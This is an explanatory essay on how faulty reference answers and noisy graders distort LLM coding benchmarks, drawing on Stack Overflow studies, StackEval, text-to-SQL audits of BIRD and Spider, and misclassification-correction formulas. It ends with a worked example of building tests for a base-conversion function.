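The participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Under the strict rule, someone who judged an answer sound despite one bad sentence counted as having missed the error. Participants also had only 20 minutes and completed about five questions each, so they spent around four minutes on each pair of answers, while the labellers spent 25 minutes on a single answer. A benchmark that relies on quick human ratings will probably accept many wrong answers, but twelve participants are too few to estimate how many.

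Later papers have set the 52% beside figures that aren't comparable with it. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) quotes it just before the result from Delile and colleagues that 74% of Stack Overflow answers and 71% of ChatGPT's were accurate. The 71% includes every ChatGPT answer that agreed with the human one, while the 48% left after subtracting the 52% includes only answers without a single wrong statement. A reader who misses this difference could conclude that ChatGPT was right 71% of the time in one study and 48% in the other, or that people beat it by 26 points. The passage also describes the 52% as answers with "incorrect and fabricated information", but fabrication is a type of factual error, and the labellers found factual errors in only 36% of the incorrect answers.

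A fair comparison between models and people requires marking their answers the same way. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* used the same 0-to-5 scale to score models' replies and replies that teachers had written to students under ordinary time pressure. The teachers averaged 2.92, and Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, averaged 3.335. Without the teachers' score, 3.335 out of 5 would have looked mediocre.

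Doing the same with Stack Overflow is harder because an accepted answer graded against itself would score 100%. Labellers would have to check both the accepted answer and the assistant's answer against documentation and running code, preferably without knowing who wrote which.

### Retesting only the failures

GPT-4 came out while the study was under way, so Kabir and colleagues checked whether it would have changed their result. They randomly picked 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly and gave them to GPT-4, which got 6 right and 15 wrong. They concluded that GPT-4 was slightly better but still had a high rate of inaccuracy.

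The test can't support that conclusion, because it left out every question that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. GPT-4 was wrong on 71% of the 21 questions tested, which all came from the 52% of the sample that GPT-3.5 got wrong. If GPT-4 failed on 71% of all the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong and answered the rest correctly, its error rate on the full sample would be 0.52 × 0.71, or about 37%. If it also got wrong a tenth of the questions that GPT-3.5 got right, the rate would be about 42%. Because the test had only 21 questions, the true share of GPT-3.5's failures that GPT-4 could fix might be anywhere from about 14% to 50%, which would put the 37% estimate between 26% and 45%.

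Chance also affects a retest of this kind, because ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question and the team asked each question once. GPT-3.5 would probably have got a few of the 21 questions right on a second try, so some of GPT-4's six successes may be due to chance rather than to its being a better model. The retest could not show the opposite effect, a model failing a question it once got right, because it included only questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Putting a fresh random sample from the 517 questions to both models would have avoided both problems for little more work.

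### StackEval's model judge

Human labelling takes 25 minutes per answer and has to be repeated for each new model. *StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024) replaced the human labellers with a model judge, which made it practical to test two dozen assistants on 925 questions in 25 programming languages. This change also gave the accepted answers more influence over the result, because the judge didn't look anything up and had only the accepted answer to compare with.

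The questions date from January 2018 to September 2023. Shah and colleagues required at least one upvote for the question and one for its accepted answer, which they describe as the community validating that the answer is correct. This is a weak test, since scores did little to separate secure from insecure code in the audits. They also dropped any question-answer pair that contained a link or an image, to keep the text easy to process. That may have removed some of the better-supported answers, since people often link to the documentation.

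Requiring an accepted answer also affects whose questions a benchmark includes. Abdelaziz (2026), in *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It*, studied all 54,637 questions posted over ten years on Stack Overflow's sister site for the Ethereum blockchain. Acceptance rates ranged from 19.8% for askers with the fewest reputation points to 66.8% for those with the most. If Stack Overflow is similar, a benchmark built this way underrepresents questions from beginners.

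The last step in building StackEval was a manual review of whether each question was clear, realistic and technically accurate. Most such benchmarks do less checking. *Beyond Code Snippets*, for example, uses accepted answers as a "practical proxy for correctness" without verifying them. But the StackEval paper doesn't report how the reviewers tested accuracy or how many answers they rejected, so readers can't estimate how many faulty references remain.

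The judge sees the question, the accepted answer and the assistant's answer, and gives a score from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means the answer is wrong or irrelevant, and 1 means it has some correct information but the user would need to search further. A score of 2 means the user could proceed without more help, and 3 means the answer adds detail that makes it better than adequate. Scores of 2 and 3 count as acceptable. The instructions allow small inaccuracies that don't affect use, and solutions that aren't the best available.

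This rule is more lenient than Kabir's on minor slips but stricter on omissions, because an accurate answer that leaves out something important scores only 1. Kabir and colleagues counted completeness separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model they studied, had 54.4% of its StackEval answers accepted, so its reported error rate was about 46%. That is close to Kabir's 52%, but the two rates count different failings on different questions, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

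Under its instructions, the judge also begins by working out the core requirements from both the question and the reference answer, so anything in the accepted answer can become a requirement, even if the asker never mentioned it.

Shah and colleagues tested how well models judge answers to 136 of the questions. One of four older models had answered each question. Human experts compared that answer with the accepted one, using the same scale, and a third expert checked their verdicts. Six models then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and their accuracy was the share of answers on which they agreed with the experts. GPT-4 Turbo agreed on 78.3% when it saw only the question and the answer, and on 83.6% when it also saw the accepted answer. Asking it to reason step by step raised agreement to 84.4% with the accepted answer but lowered it to 73.9% without it.

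Shah and colleagues conclude that judging is more reliable with a reference than without one. GPT-4 Turbo gained the most from the reference, but its gain amounts to only about seven of the 136 answers. The other five judges gained between 0.8 and 1.6 points, which is one or two answers. The paper's margins of error, mostly under two points, come from running the test ten times and don't account for the small number of questions.

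A larger doubt concerns the experts' verdicts, because the experts compared each answer with the same accepted answer that the judge later saw. Suppose the accepted answer uses the old pandas `append` and the assistant suggests `concat`. An expert who doesn't know that pandas has dropped `append` might mark the `concat` answer unacceptable. A judge that sees only the question might accept `concat` and be marked wrong for disagreeing with the expert. If the judge also sees the accepted answer, it might reject `concat`, and its measured accuracy would rise because it made the same mistake as the expert.

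A good reference can also make the judge more accurate by revealing an error it would otherwise miss. The experiment can't separate the two effects, so the 5.3 points are an upper estimate of how much the references improved GPT-4 Turbo's judgement in that test. To separate them, experts would have to label the answers from documentation and test runs, without seeing the accepted answer.

References may also reduce the tendency of some models to favour their own work. Without a reference, two of the six judges scored their own answers higher than other judges did, by a margin that was barely statistically significant. None did with the reference, but a test this small could easily miss a modest bias.

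The judge's reliability matters more as assistants improve. In StackEval's results, OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, got 95.5% of its answers accepted, leaving about 42 failures in 925 questions. The best judge in the experiment disagreed with the experts on almost 16% of answers, more than three times the error rate it would need to measure. Some of the 42 rejected answers may be sound but differ from the reference, and some of the accepted ones may be wrong. StackEval therefore can't reliably rank two assistants this strong.

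### Newer questions and newer models

Shah and colleagues built a second set, StackUnseen, from questions posted after September 2023, which most of the models could not have seen in training. Every model did worse on it. Acceptance fell from 95.5% to 83.0% for o1-preview, from 83.0% to 55.7% for GPT-4o, and from 54.4% to 22.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo's reported error rate was therefore 46% on the older questions and 78% on the newer ones, even though the scale and the kind of reference were the same.

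One explanation is contamination. A model that has memorised the accepted answer can reproduce it and get full marks, whether or not the answer is right. *Beyond Code Snippets* gives some direct evidence of this. It reports replies that matched the accepted answer almost word for word, including distinctive phrases such as "Stateful Behaviour" for a feature of the testing tool WireMock. The models also scored lower on questions posted after their training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score out of 10 fell from 6.59 to 5.44, and GPT-4o's fell from 6.97 to 5.97.

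Contamination also makes outdated references more harmful, because a model that has memorised an obsolete answer can outscore one that has learned the current method.

But memorised answers needn't explain the whole fall, because new questions also tend to concern software that the model has never seen. In *CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested models on questions from GitHub projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 11% of the questions about recent projects but 74% of those about 50 projects that an AI had written for the experiment, although both sets were new to it. They attribute the gap mainly to library and language versions that came out after the model's training, and partly to poor documentation in the real projects. A lower score on new questions could therefore come from memorised answers to the old questions, unfamiliar software in the new ones, or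 both, and a benchmark maker would need to look for copied answers to tell these explanations apart.

The most recent comparison with accepted answers, *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026), uses far newer models. Hu, Chen and colleagues gave each of 363 Stack Overflow questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design computer chips, to one of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3.5. Nineteen engineers with one to three years' experience then judged whether the model's answer covered the core of the accepted answer. The answers covered it fully in 50.7% of cases, partly in 41.3%, and not at all in 7.7%.

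Hu's engineers found that 49% of the answers left out some of what the accepted answer said, whereas Kabir's labellers found a wrong statement in 52%. Because the figures count different things, their closeness doesn't show that assistants hardly improved in three years. Hu and colleagues say that the shortfall shouldn't be read as a failure of correctness, because the accepted answer may not be the only good one.

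They didn't check correctness themselves. Many of the answers are code fragments or explanations that can't be run on their own in chip-design tools, so nobody knows how many of the 49% were wrong. People given a choice of answers don't always prefer the accepted one. In Amendola and colleagues' study, LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, agreed with the crowd workers 76% of the time, ten points more often than the askers did.

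The design of the hardware study may have raised or lowered the coverage figure. The engineers could see which answer was the accepted one, which may have led them to treat it as the standard. The questions were also old enough to be in the models' training data. In addition, 65.7% of the models' answers contained redundant material, typically several alternative solutions, compared with 4.4% of the human answers. An answer with several solutions is more likely to include the accepted one, so this redundancy raises coverage even though the engineers counted it as a fault.

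Kim and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of the single right answer. They had a model read each GitHub discussion and list the conditions that any acceptable answer must meet, then graded assistants against those conditions instead of a human's answer. They told the model to state what the user needs, not how to achieve it. Requiring `numpy.where`, for example, would be too specific, but requiring the code to select values from a whole array in one operation would leave room for other methods. An assistant can therefore meet the conditions with a solution that nobody in the discussion thought of.

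The conditions are also imperfect. Kim and colleagues had 21 contractors with programming experience review 663 conditions from 70 discussions, and the reviewers judged 86.3% of them accurate but only 65.7% complete. An inaccurate condition can cause a false rejection, and a missing one can let an incomplete answer through. Two software engineers who separately graded 310 model answers agreed with each other 78% of the time, and the model judge agreed with them 66% of the time on average. The best model in the test, ChatGPT 4.1 Mini, resolved 16% of the questions about recent projects. It had to work through a conversation in a full project and run code where needed, so the change of reference alone can't explain the low score.

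## Working out how far bad references move a score

The effect of a grader's mistakes on the measured error rate depends on the true error rate (*e*), the share of correct answers that the grader rejects (*f*) and the share of wrong answers that it accepts (*m*). The arithmetic is the same whether the grader errs because an accepted answer is outdated, a test is too strict or an expert skimmed the code.

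### From the true rate to the reported rate

Wrong answers make up a share *e* of the total, and the grader catches all but a fraction *m* of them, which adds e(1 − m) to the reported error rate. Correct answers make up the remaining 1 − e, and the grader rejects a fraction *f* of them, which adds (1 − e)f. The reported rate, *O*, is the sum:

**O = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f**

The formula can be checked against figures from Kabir and colleagues. If a grader had rejected every ChatGPT answer that differed from the accepted one, and those included every wrong answer, *f* would be 26/48, or 54%, and *m* would be zero. The formula then gives 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.54 = 0.78, which matches the 78% of answers that differed in their data.

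A better grader might reject 10% of correct answers and accept 10% of incorrect ones. The table shows how it would mark 1,000 answers from assistants of different quality.

| True error rate | Wrong answers marked wrong | Correct answers marked wrong | Reported error rate | Share of reported errors that are the grader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 26% | 31% |
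| 5% | 45 | 95 | 14% | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 10.8% | 92% |

The mistakes cancel for the assistant that is wrong half the time, so its reported failure rate is exactly right. The assistant that is wrong 5% of the time has a reported failure rate nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of its 140 reported failures are good answers.

The reported error rate differs from the true error rate, e, by f − e(f + m), which is zero when e = f/(f + m). The reported rate is too high below that point and too low above it. When f and m are equal, the crossing point is 50%. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers (f) and accepts 2% of wrong ones (m), the crossing point is 83%, so almost every assistant looks worse than it is. If those two rates are swapped, the crossing point is 17%, and a mediocre assistant looks better than it is.

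The same formula can be rearranged as a straight line, O = f + (1 − f − m)e. A perfect assistant, with *e* at zero, still gets a reported error rate of *f*. This is why a grader that was good enough for the models of 2022 can be useless for those of 2026. As assistants improve, they give fewer wrong answers for the grader to catch and more correct ones for it to reject.

The line also limits *f*, because the reported failure rate can't be lower than *f* unless the grader is worse than guessing. StackEval's judge, for example, can't have rejected much more than 4.5% of o1-preview's correct answers, because it rejected only 4.5% of all the model's answers. If the judge was as error-prone as the best judge in the paper's experiment with older models, either most of its mistakes were accepting wrong answers or it treated o1-preview's answers differently.

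### Working backwards

Solving the formula for *e* gives the true rate from the reported one:

**e = (O − f) / (1 − f − m)**

For the assistant with a reported rate of 14%, the corrected rate is (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80, or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to scores from model judges.

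Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, describe a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In an earlier trial, the test had found 208 of 221 people with HIV and had wrongly flagged one of 32 people without it. The corrected rate is 2.4%, so more than half of the positives were probably false alarms. The standard error of that estimate is 3.7 points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the false alarm rate is based on one false alarm among 32 people. Anyone who corrects a coding score faces the same problem, since they have to estimate *f* and *m* from a sample of checked answers.

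The correction fails when *f* and *m* add up to 100%, because the formula then divides by zero. Such a grader is as likely to mark a correct answer wrong as an incorrect one, so its marks carry no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result is unstable close to that point. If *f* and *m* are both 45%, the formula divides by 0.1, and a chance error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

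In the extreme case, a grader never marks anything wrong. Its *f* is zero and its *m* is 100%, so it reports 0% errors however good or bad the assistant is. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on model judges that check AI agents handling transactions, concludes that a reported 0% sets no limit on the true rate unless people check some of the answers independently. It also gives an example in which a judge catches only about a fifth of the errors and raises no false alarms, so a reported rate of 10% implies a true rate of about 50%. The paper offers this as an order of magnitude, because it measured how many kinds of error the judge caught, not how many individual errors.

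The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. With *f* and *m* at 10%, a reported rate of 8% gives a true rate of −2.5%. In a small sample, this may be due to chance. Otherwise, *f* and *m* come from different questions or models and don't apply here. Edwards and colleagues consider the lack of suitable measurements perhaps the largest barrier to using the method.

### Smaller gaps between models

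When one grader marks two assistants, it may make mistakes at the same rates on both, passing a share *f* of wrong answers and failing a share *m* of correct ones. Subtracting one reported pass rate from the other then cancels the constant term *f*, which leaves the true gap multiplied by 1 − *f* − *m*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the reported rate as a linear function of the true rate, with this slope. A true gap of ten points is reported as eight if *f* and *m* are both 10%, and as six if both are 20%.

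Bad references distort the ratio between two error rates more than the difference between them. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time makes five times as many errors as one that is wrong 1% of the time, but their reported error rates, 14% and 10.8%, differ by a factor of only 1.3.

Smaller gaps are also harder to tell from chance. Suppose two assistants have true error rates of 5% and 15%, and each answers its own random sample of questions. With the 10% grader, the reported rates are 14% and 22%. A tester then needs about 2.6 times as many questions to detect the difference as reliably as with a perfect grader.

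### Counting broken tasks instead

People who audit a benchmark usually count faulty tasks, because they can do that without looking at any assistant's answers. A broken task is one whose prompt, reference or tests are too faulty to show whether an answer is right. If a share α of the tasks is broken, and an assistant passes a share *p* of the sound tasks and a share *q* of the broken ones, then

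**reported accuracy = (1 − α)p + αq**

In *UniCode*, a benchmark of programming puzzles that language models generate, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this to argue that a few broken tasks do little harm. In their example, 6% of tasks are broken, and the model passes 80% of the sound tasks and 50% of the broken ones. Its reported accuracy is 0.94 × 80% + 0.06 × 50%, or 78.2%, which is 1.8 points too low. This bias is the share of broken tasks, α, times the difference between the two pass rates, so it can't exceed α, here six points. Adding tasks reduces the chance error, from about 3.6 points with 500 tasks to 0.8 with 10,000, but not the bias.

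This is reassuring for a model that passes 80% of the sound tasks. But a model that passes 99% of them and none of the broken ones has a reported accuracy of 93.1%. Its reported error rate is 6.9%, against a true rate of 1%, and six of every seven failures come from broken tasks. No model could score above 94% on that benchmark.

Rearranging the formula gives p = (reported accuracy − αq)/(1 − α). Auditors will usually know α and q only roughly, so Zheng and colleagues also give a formula for a range, but its upper end mistakenly uses the smallest possible α. Suppose an auditor in their example knows only that α is between 0 and 6% and q is between 0 and 50%. Their formula then puts the lower end at 80% and the upper end at 78.2%. The correct range runs from 78.2%, if no task is broken, to 83.2%, if 6% are broken and the model passes none of them.

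### Whether rankings survive

People often defend a noisy benchmark by arguing that the noise affects every model equally, so the scores may be off but the ranking is still right. Under the straight-line formula, the ranking does hold as long as *f* and *m* are the same for every model and add up to less than 100%.

A small difference in how often the grader rejects each assistant's correct answers can reverse their ranking. Suppose assistant A is wrong 10% of the time and B 12%, and the grader accepts 10% of the wrong answers from both. If it rejects 12% of A's correct answers and 8% of B's, A's reported error rate is 19.8% and B's is 17.8%, so B ranks higher even though it is wrong more often.

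Bad references are likely to affect some assistants' scores more than others. An assistant trained on the faulty answers that the references came from, or one that memorised the references, will repeat their mistakes, and the grader will mark those mistakes correct. An assistant that prefers a newer library or a less common method will have more of its good answers rejected. Developers also tune their systems on public benchmarks, and can end up fitting them to the habits of whoever wrote the references.

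Text-to-SQL benchmarks are a good place to test the defence, because researchers have corrected the references and rescored the same systems. Text-to-SQL systems turn an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The grader runs the system's query and a human-written reference query on the same database and marks the system right if the results match.

### The text-to-SQL audit

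Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited two benchmarks in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. BIRD has a public development set of 1,534 questions. Its makers chose 500 of these for a smaller set, Mini-Dev, of which 498 are distinct. Spider 2.0-Snow has longer and harder queries, and its makers had published the references for 121 of its 547 questions.

For each question in the audit, a program built on OpenAI's o3 model ran up to 30 steps of checks against the database and wrote a report. Two authors then independently checked every question the program had flagged as wrong or ambiguous, and all four authors discussed any disagreement. Finally, they looked for the same kinds of mistake in other questions about the same database. For BIRD, they also added 161 faulty questions that the company Arcwise had found earlier.

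They found faults in 263 of the 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider questions (62.8%). The program was useful for finding faults, but its flags were not always right. On BIRD, they confirmed 228 of the 274 questions it flagged.

One of the faulty BIRD questions asks what percentage of the cards without power in a card-game database are in French. The database keeps the cards in one table and their translations in another, with one row for each card in each language. The reference query joins the two tables and divides the number of French rows by the total number of rows, so a card with five translations, one of them French, counts once in the numerator and five times in the denominator. The reference result is 12.97%. Counting each card once, with the keyword `DISTINCT`, gives 14,892 of 31,053 cards, or 47.96%. The evaluation therefore falsely rejects a system that returns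 47.96% and falsely accepts one that repeats the annotator's mistake.

The 52.8% is the share of questions with an error in the wording, the hint, the reference query or the fit between them, so it doesn't mean that the grader mismarks half of all answers. Of the 263 faulty questions, 78 had an ambiguity, and a system that happens to read an ambiguous question as the annotator did will still get a fair mark. A faulty query can also return the right result on the data at hand. Measuring the effect on scores requires fixing the faults and marking the systems again.

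#### Sixteen systems marked again

Jin, Zhu and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 hints, and added rows to the database in six cases where a wrong query would otherwise have returned the right result. Then they ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions.

Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. CHESS, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, rose from 62% to 81% and from 7th place to a tie for 1st, while Contextual-SQL fell from 1st to 7th.

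If we treat the corrected version as the truth, we can also estimate *f* and *m* for some of the systems. Jin, Zhu and colleagues published some of the counts in the last two columns of this table, and the others can be found by subtraction.

| System | Original accuracy (rank) | Corrected accuracy (rank) | Right answers the original marked wrong | Wrong answers the original marked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
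| CHESS | 62% (7) | 81% (1) | 26 of 81 (32%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 75% (5) | 20 of 75 (27%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 71% (7) | 12 of 71 (17%) | 14 of 29 (48%) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 69% (11) | 12 of 69 (17%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| DTS-SQL | 60% (9) | 56% (15) | 7 of 56 (13%) | 11 of 44 (25%) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15) | 52% (16) | 9 of 52 (17%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |

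These figures are rough because the denominators are small, the systems include the extremes, and the systems wrote new queries for the corrected questions, so some answers changed as well as the marks. Even so, the rates differ widely. About a third of CHESS's good answers failed against the original references, compared with about a sixth of Contextual-SQL's. About half of Contextual-SQL's bad answers passed, compared with about an eighth of MAC-SQL's. Contextual-SQL generates several queries and picks one with a scoring model called ctx-bird-reward-250121. The name suggests that its developers trained it on BIRD, which may be why it gives higher scores to queries that match BIRD's mistakes.

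In two of the corrected questions, the annotator had left `DISTINCT` out of a count. CHESS was marked wrong on both in the original version and right in the corrected one. SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned to write SQL, made the annotator's mistake on both, so it was marked right originally and wrong after the correction. It may have learned this from its training examples, though the study doesn't test that.

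MCI-SQL, a more recent system, has a built-in rule of this kind. BIRD's hints give a patient's age as the current year minus the year of birth, which is one year too high for anyone whose birthday is still to come that year. Jin, Zhu and colleagues list this among the benchmark's errors. *MCI-SQL* (2026) includes the same subtraction among the rules the system must follow when it finishes a query.

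#### What 100 questions can support

A score on 100 questions has a margin of error of eight to ten points, and ten of the 16 systems originally scored between 56% and 62%, so two or three questions can move one of them several places. The rank changes of up to nine places therefore matter less than they seem to, and the corrected ranking is not a reliable basis for choosing between systems that are a few points apart.

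The rank correlations are better evidence. Spearman's coefficient is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 uncorrected questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the whole development set, so the small sample kept most of the order. After the correction, the ranking on the same 100 questions had a correlation of only 0.32 with their ranking before it. With only 16 systems, the 0.32 is imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7.

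CHESS's rise is also hard to put down to luck. It gained 26 questions and lost seven, and if the corrections made no difference, a split that uneven would come up far less than 1% of the time. The split is somewhat less surprising given that CHESS was picked for having the biggest gain of 16 systems. CHESS also came first on four differently corrected versions of the sample, including one where people repaired only the queries and left unclear questions as they were. The rest of the order was less stable, and Contextual-SQL ranged from 7th to 13th on those versions.

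A bigger worry is that an o3-based program helped make the corrections. The authors revised each question until they and the program agreed, for up to three rounds. If o3 and GPT-4o tend to read unclear questions the same way, the corrections would favour systems built on GPT-4o, such as MAC-SQL and the joint first-place systems, CHESS and GenaSQL. This can't fully explain the score changes, because Alpha-SQL, which runs on an Alibaba model, gained 13 points, while OpenSearch-SQL, which also uses GPT-4o, lost two.

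#### Other corrections to BIRD

The MCI-SQL team corrected BIRD independently. Ten graduate students spent 15 days on all 1,534 questions and changed 412, or 27%, compared with 48% in the sample of Jin, Zhu and colleagues. The two teams had different rules. The students kept a reference query if a better one gave the same result, and they left misleading hints alone unless a question was ambiguous. An auditor's count of broken tasks depends heavily on such rules.

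On the 412 changed questions, MCI-SQL's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, while that of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, an open model trained on SQL problems, rose only from 42% to 44%. On the whole set, the gap between the two systems widened from 3.3 points to 8.5. For the bad references to have lowered both scores equally, the corrections would have had to fall on questions that both systems were answering well. But the people who corrected the benchmark also built MCI-SQL, and they will naturally have settled unclear questions the way that seemed right to them when they designed it.

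False acceptances can reorder systems too. Evaluations usually compare the results of the generated query and the reference query on one database. *SpotIt* (2025) instead used formal verification to search for any database on which the two would give different results. The reported accuracy of ten leading systems on BIRD fell by 11.3% to 14.2%. Although the drops were similar, the systems were close enough together that the ranking changed substantially. SpotIt still compares each answer with the reference query, so some of the queries it newly rejects may be better than the reference.

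BIRD's makers have since reviewed their whole development set and released a corrected version (BIRD, 2025). Corrections need checking too. The Spider 2.0 team had reworded 71 of the 121 questions before the audit, but Jin, Zhu and colleagues found that the rewording lowered the share of faulty questions only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new faults in six.

### Hardware code

Faults and big changes in scores are less common in some other benchmarks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL-BenchMT*, examined six sets of tasks that ask for RTL, the kind of code that engineers use to describe digital circuits. They ran several models on the tasks and collected those that every model kept failing. An AI agent compared the models' code with the task description and the reference, and human engineers checked its findings. They found flaws in 47 of the 676 tasks, with between 4% and 10% of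 each set affected. Nearly half of the 99 tasks that every model failed were flawed.

A typical flaw is that the test requires the main circuit module to be named `TopModule`, but the description doesn't include that name. GPT-4o wrote correct logic but failed because it named the module `TopLevel`.

After the team repaired the descriptions, they tested two models again. GPT-4o gained between 1.1 and 3.8 points on five of the sets and lost 1.3 on the sixth. Claude 3.7's score changed by at most 1.3 points on all six. On the set where GPT-4o gained most, Claude's lead shrank from 12.8 points to 8.7. Neither model overtook the other on any set, though on one set a two-point lead became a tie.

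These results show a weakness in the broken-task formula, which assumes that a model would pass repaired tasks at its usual rate. On that same set, 9% of the tasks were flawed, and every model had been failing them. If the repaired tasks had been as easy as the rest, Claude, which passed about 80% of the set, should have gained around seven points, but it gained nothing. Either the repaired tasks were still unusually hard or the repairs didn't remove every obstacle.

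The method starts from tasks that every model fails, so it also can't find tests that accept wrong code or flaws that make only some of the models fail. Flaws that affect only some models are the most likely to change a ranking.

### Code review

The most recent re-scoring shows how bad references affect the scores of good systems. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated a study by Jin and Chen, a different team from the one that audited BIRD. Jin and Chen gave language models a written requirement and a short program and asked whether the program met the requirement. When they also asked a model to explain its verdict and propose a fix, it rejected more of the programs that the benchmark labelled correct. Those labels are the references here, and the study counts a model's rejection of a program labelled correct as an error.

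Many of the labels were wrong. For one benchmark, MBPP, the released code defined its tests but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 meant to be faulty. MBPP also had 533 supposedly correct programs, but only 91 were distinct, so a single bad program could count against a model several times, and eight bad ones counted 46 times in total.

Farrag gave the programs to six current models and scored the models against three sets of labels. The audited labels come from running stronger tests. For the adjudicated labels, Farrag also compared disputed programs with their written requirements and looked for inputs on which they failed. This turned up 79 defective programs that had passed the audit. One was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7.

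| Labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 points |
| Audited | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 points |
| Adjudicated | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 points |

The bottom row is close to the worked example in which a true 5% shows up as 14%. According to the adjudicated labels, about two thirds of the errors in the audited row came from the references, not the models. The comparison with the released labels is harder to interpret, because between the first and second rows Farrag also added Java programs and changed how the scores were combined.

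The last column shows that the bad labels made the difference between the prompts look more than twice as large as it was. This is more surprising, because if they had affected both prompts equally, they would have made the difference look smaller. A likely reason is that models asked to explain and fix a program were better at spotting real defects in programs labelled correct, and the benchmark counted these catches as mistakes. Farrag found 39 defective programs by checking those that at least one model had rejected under the longer prompt, and in 29 cases a model had already named the defect.

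The adjudicated figures are probably a little too low, because Farrag mostly examined programs that a model had rejected. A defective program that every model accepted would still be counted as correct, which would make the models look more accurate than they are. The figures also depend on what counts as a defect. In 29 programs, the only fault appeared at a numeric limit, for example when a total became too large for a Java integer. If those programs count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%, a difference of 3.7 points between the prompts.

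## Grading by running the code

An execution test gives the same mark to any two programs that behave alike, so a correct answer doesn't have to resemble the reference. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 Python problems and recorded whether each solution passed the tests and whether it called every library function that the human-written solution called. Gemini 2.0 Flash, once it could use an error message to correct failed attempts, passed on 70.4% of the problems but made all the expected calls on only 49.4%. At least 21% of its solutions therefore passed without making all the expected calls, and a grader that required those calls would have rejected them.

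A test result still depends on the prompt, the program that produced the expected outputs, the inputs and the software installed on the test machine. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) made the task descriptions in MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python tasks, ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, but kept the original tests. Pass rates fell by 20 to 40 percentage points for models of that time. One description asked for the volume of a triangular prism. When the new version left out the word "triangular", a model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. That is a reasonable answer to the new description, but it fails tests written for the old one. So some of the drop comes from tests that no longer fit their prompts, not from worse programming.

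### Building tests for one function

Suppose a benchmark maker wants a function that writes numbers in other bases, so that 8 in base 3 becomes "22" (two threes and two ones). The first draft of the requirement is "Write `change_base(x, base)`, which returns the whole number x, written in the given base, as a string." Two people then solve it without seeing each other's work:

```python
# First solution
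def change_base(x, base):
    digits = ""
    while x > 0:
        digits = str(x % base) + digits
        x = x // base
    return digits

# Second solution
def change_base(x, base):
    if x < base:
        return str(x)
    return change_base(x // base, base) + str(x % base)
```

In Python, `//` divides and drops the remainder, and `%` gives the remainder. Both solutions build the answer from the remainders, the first with a loop and the second by calling itself on the result of the division.

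The maker next picks two ordinary inputs and then some edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what the requirement covers. Here the edge cases are zero, a negative number and a base above 10.

| Input | First solution | Second solution | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in base 3 | "22" | "22" | "22" |
| 9 in base 3 | "100" | "100" | "100" |
| 0 in base 3 | "" (empty) | "0" | "0" |
| −5 in base 3 | "" (empty) | "-5" | "-12" |
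| 11 in base 12 | "11" | "11" | "B", by the usual convention |

The first solution would have passed if the tests had covered only 8 and 9, although it returns an empty string for zero. Adding zero to the tests exposes the mistake. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) reports 19 model-written programs that passed every HumanEval test and were still wrong, including one by GPT-3.5 that made the same mistake, returning an empty string where the answer was "0".

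The requirement doesn't cover the negative number, so the maker can either say how to write negative numbers or rule them out. Comparing solutions can't catch the error in the last row, because both people made the same mistake. In base 12, "11" means thirteen. A different kind of check finds the error, such as converting the string back with Python's `int("11", 12)`, which gives 13. The maker limits the requirement to x of zero or more and bases from 2 to 10, and adopts the second solution as the reference.

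The last step is *mutation testing*. The maker plants small bugs in the reference, one at a time, and runs the tests on each faulty copy, called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

| Change to the second solution | 8 in base 3 | 9 in base 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | "22" | "100" |
| `x < base` becomes `x <= base` | "22" | "30" |
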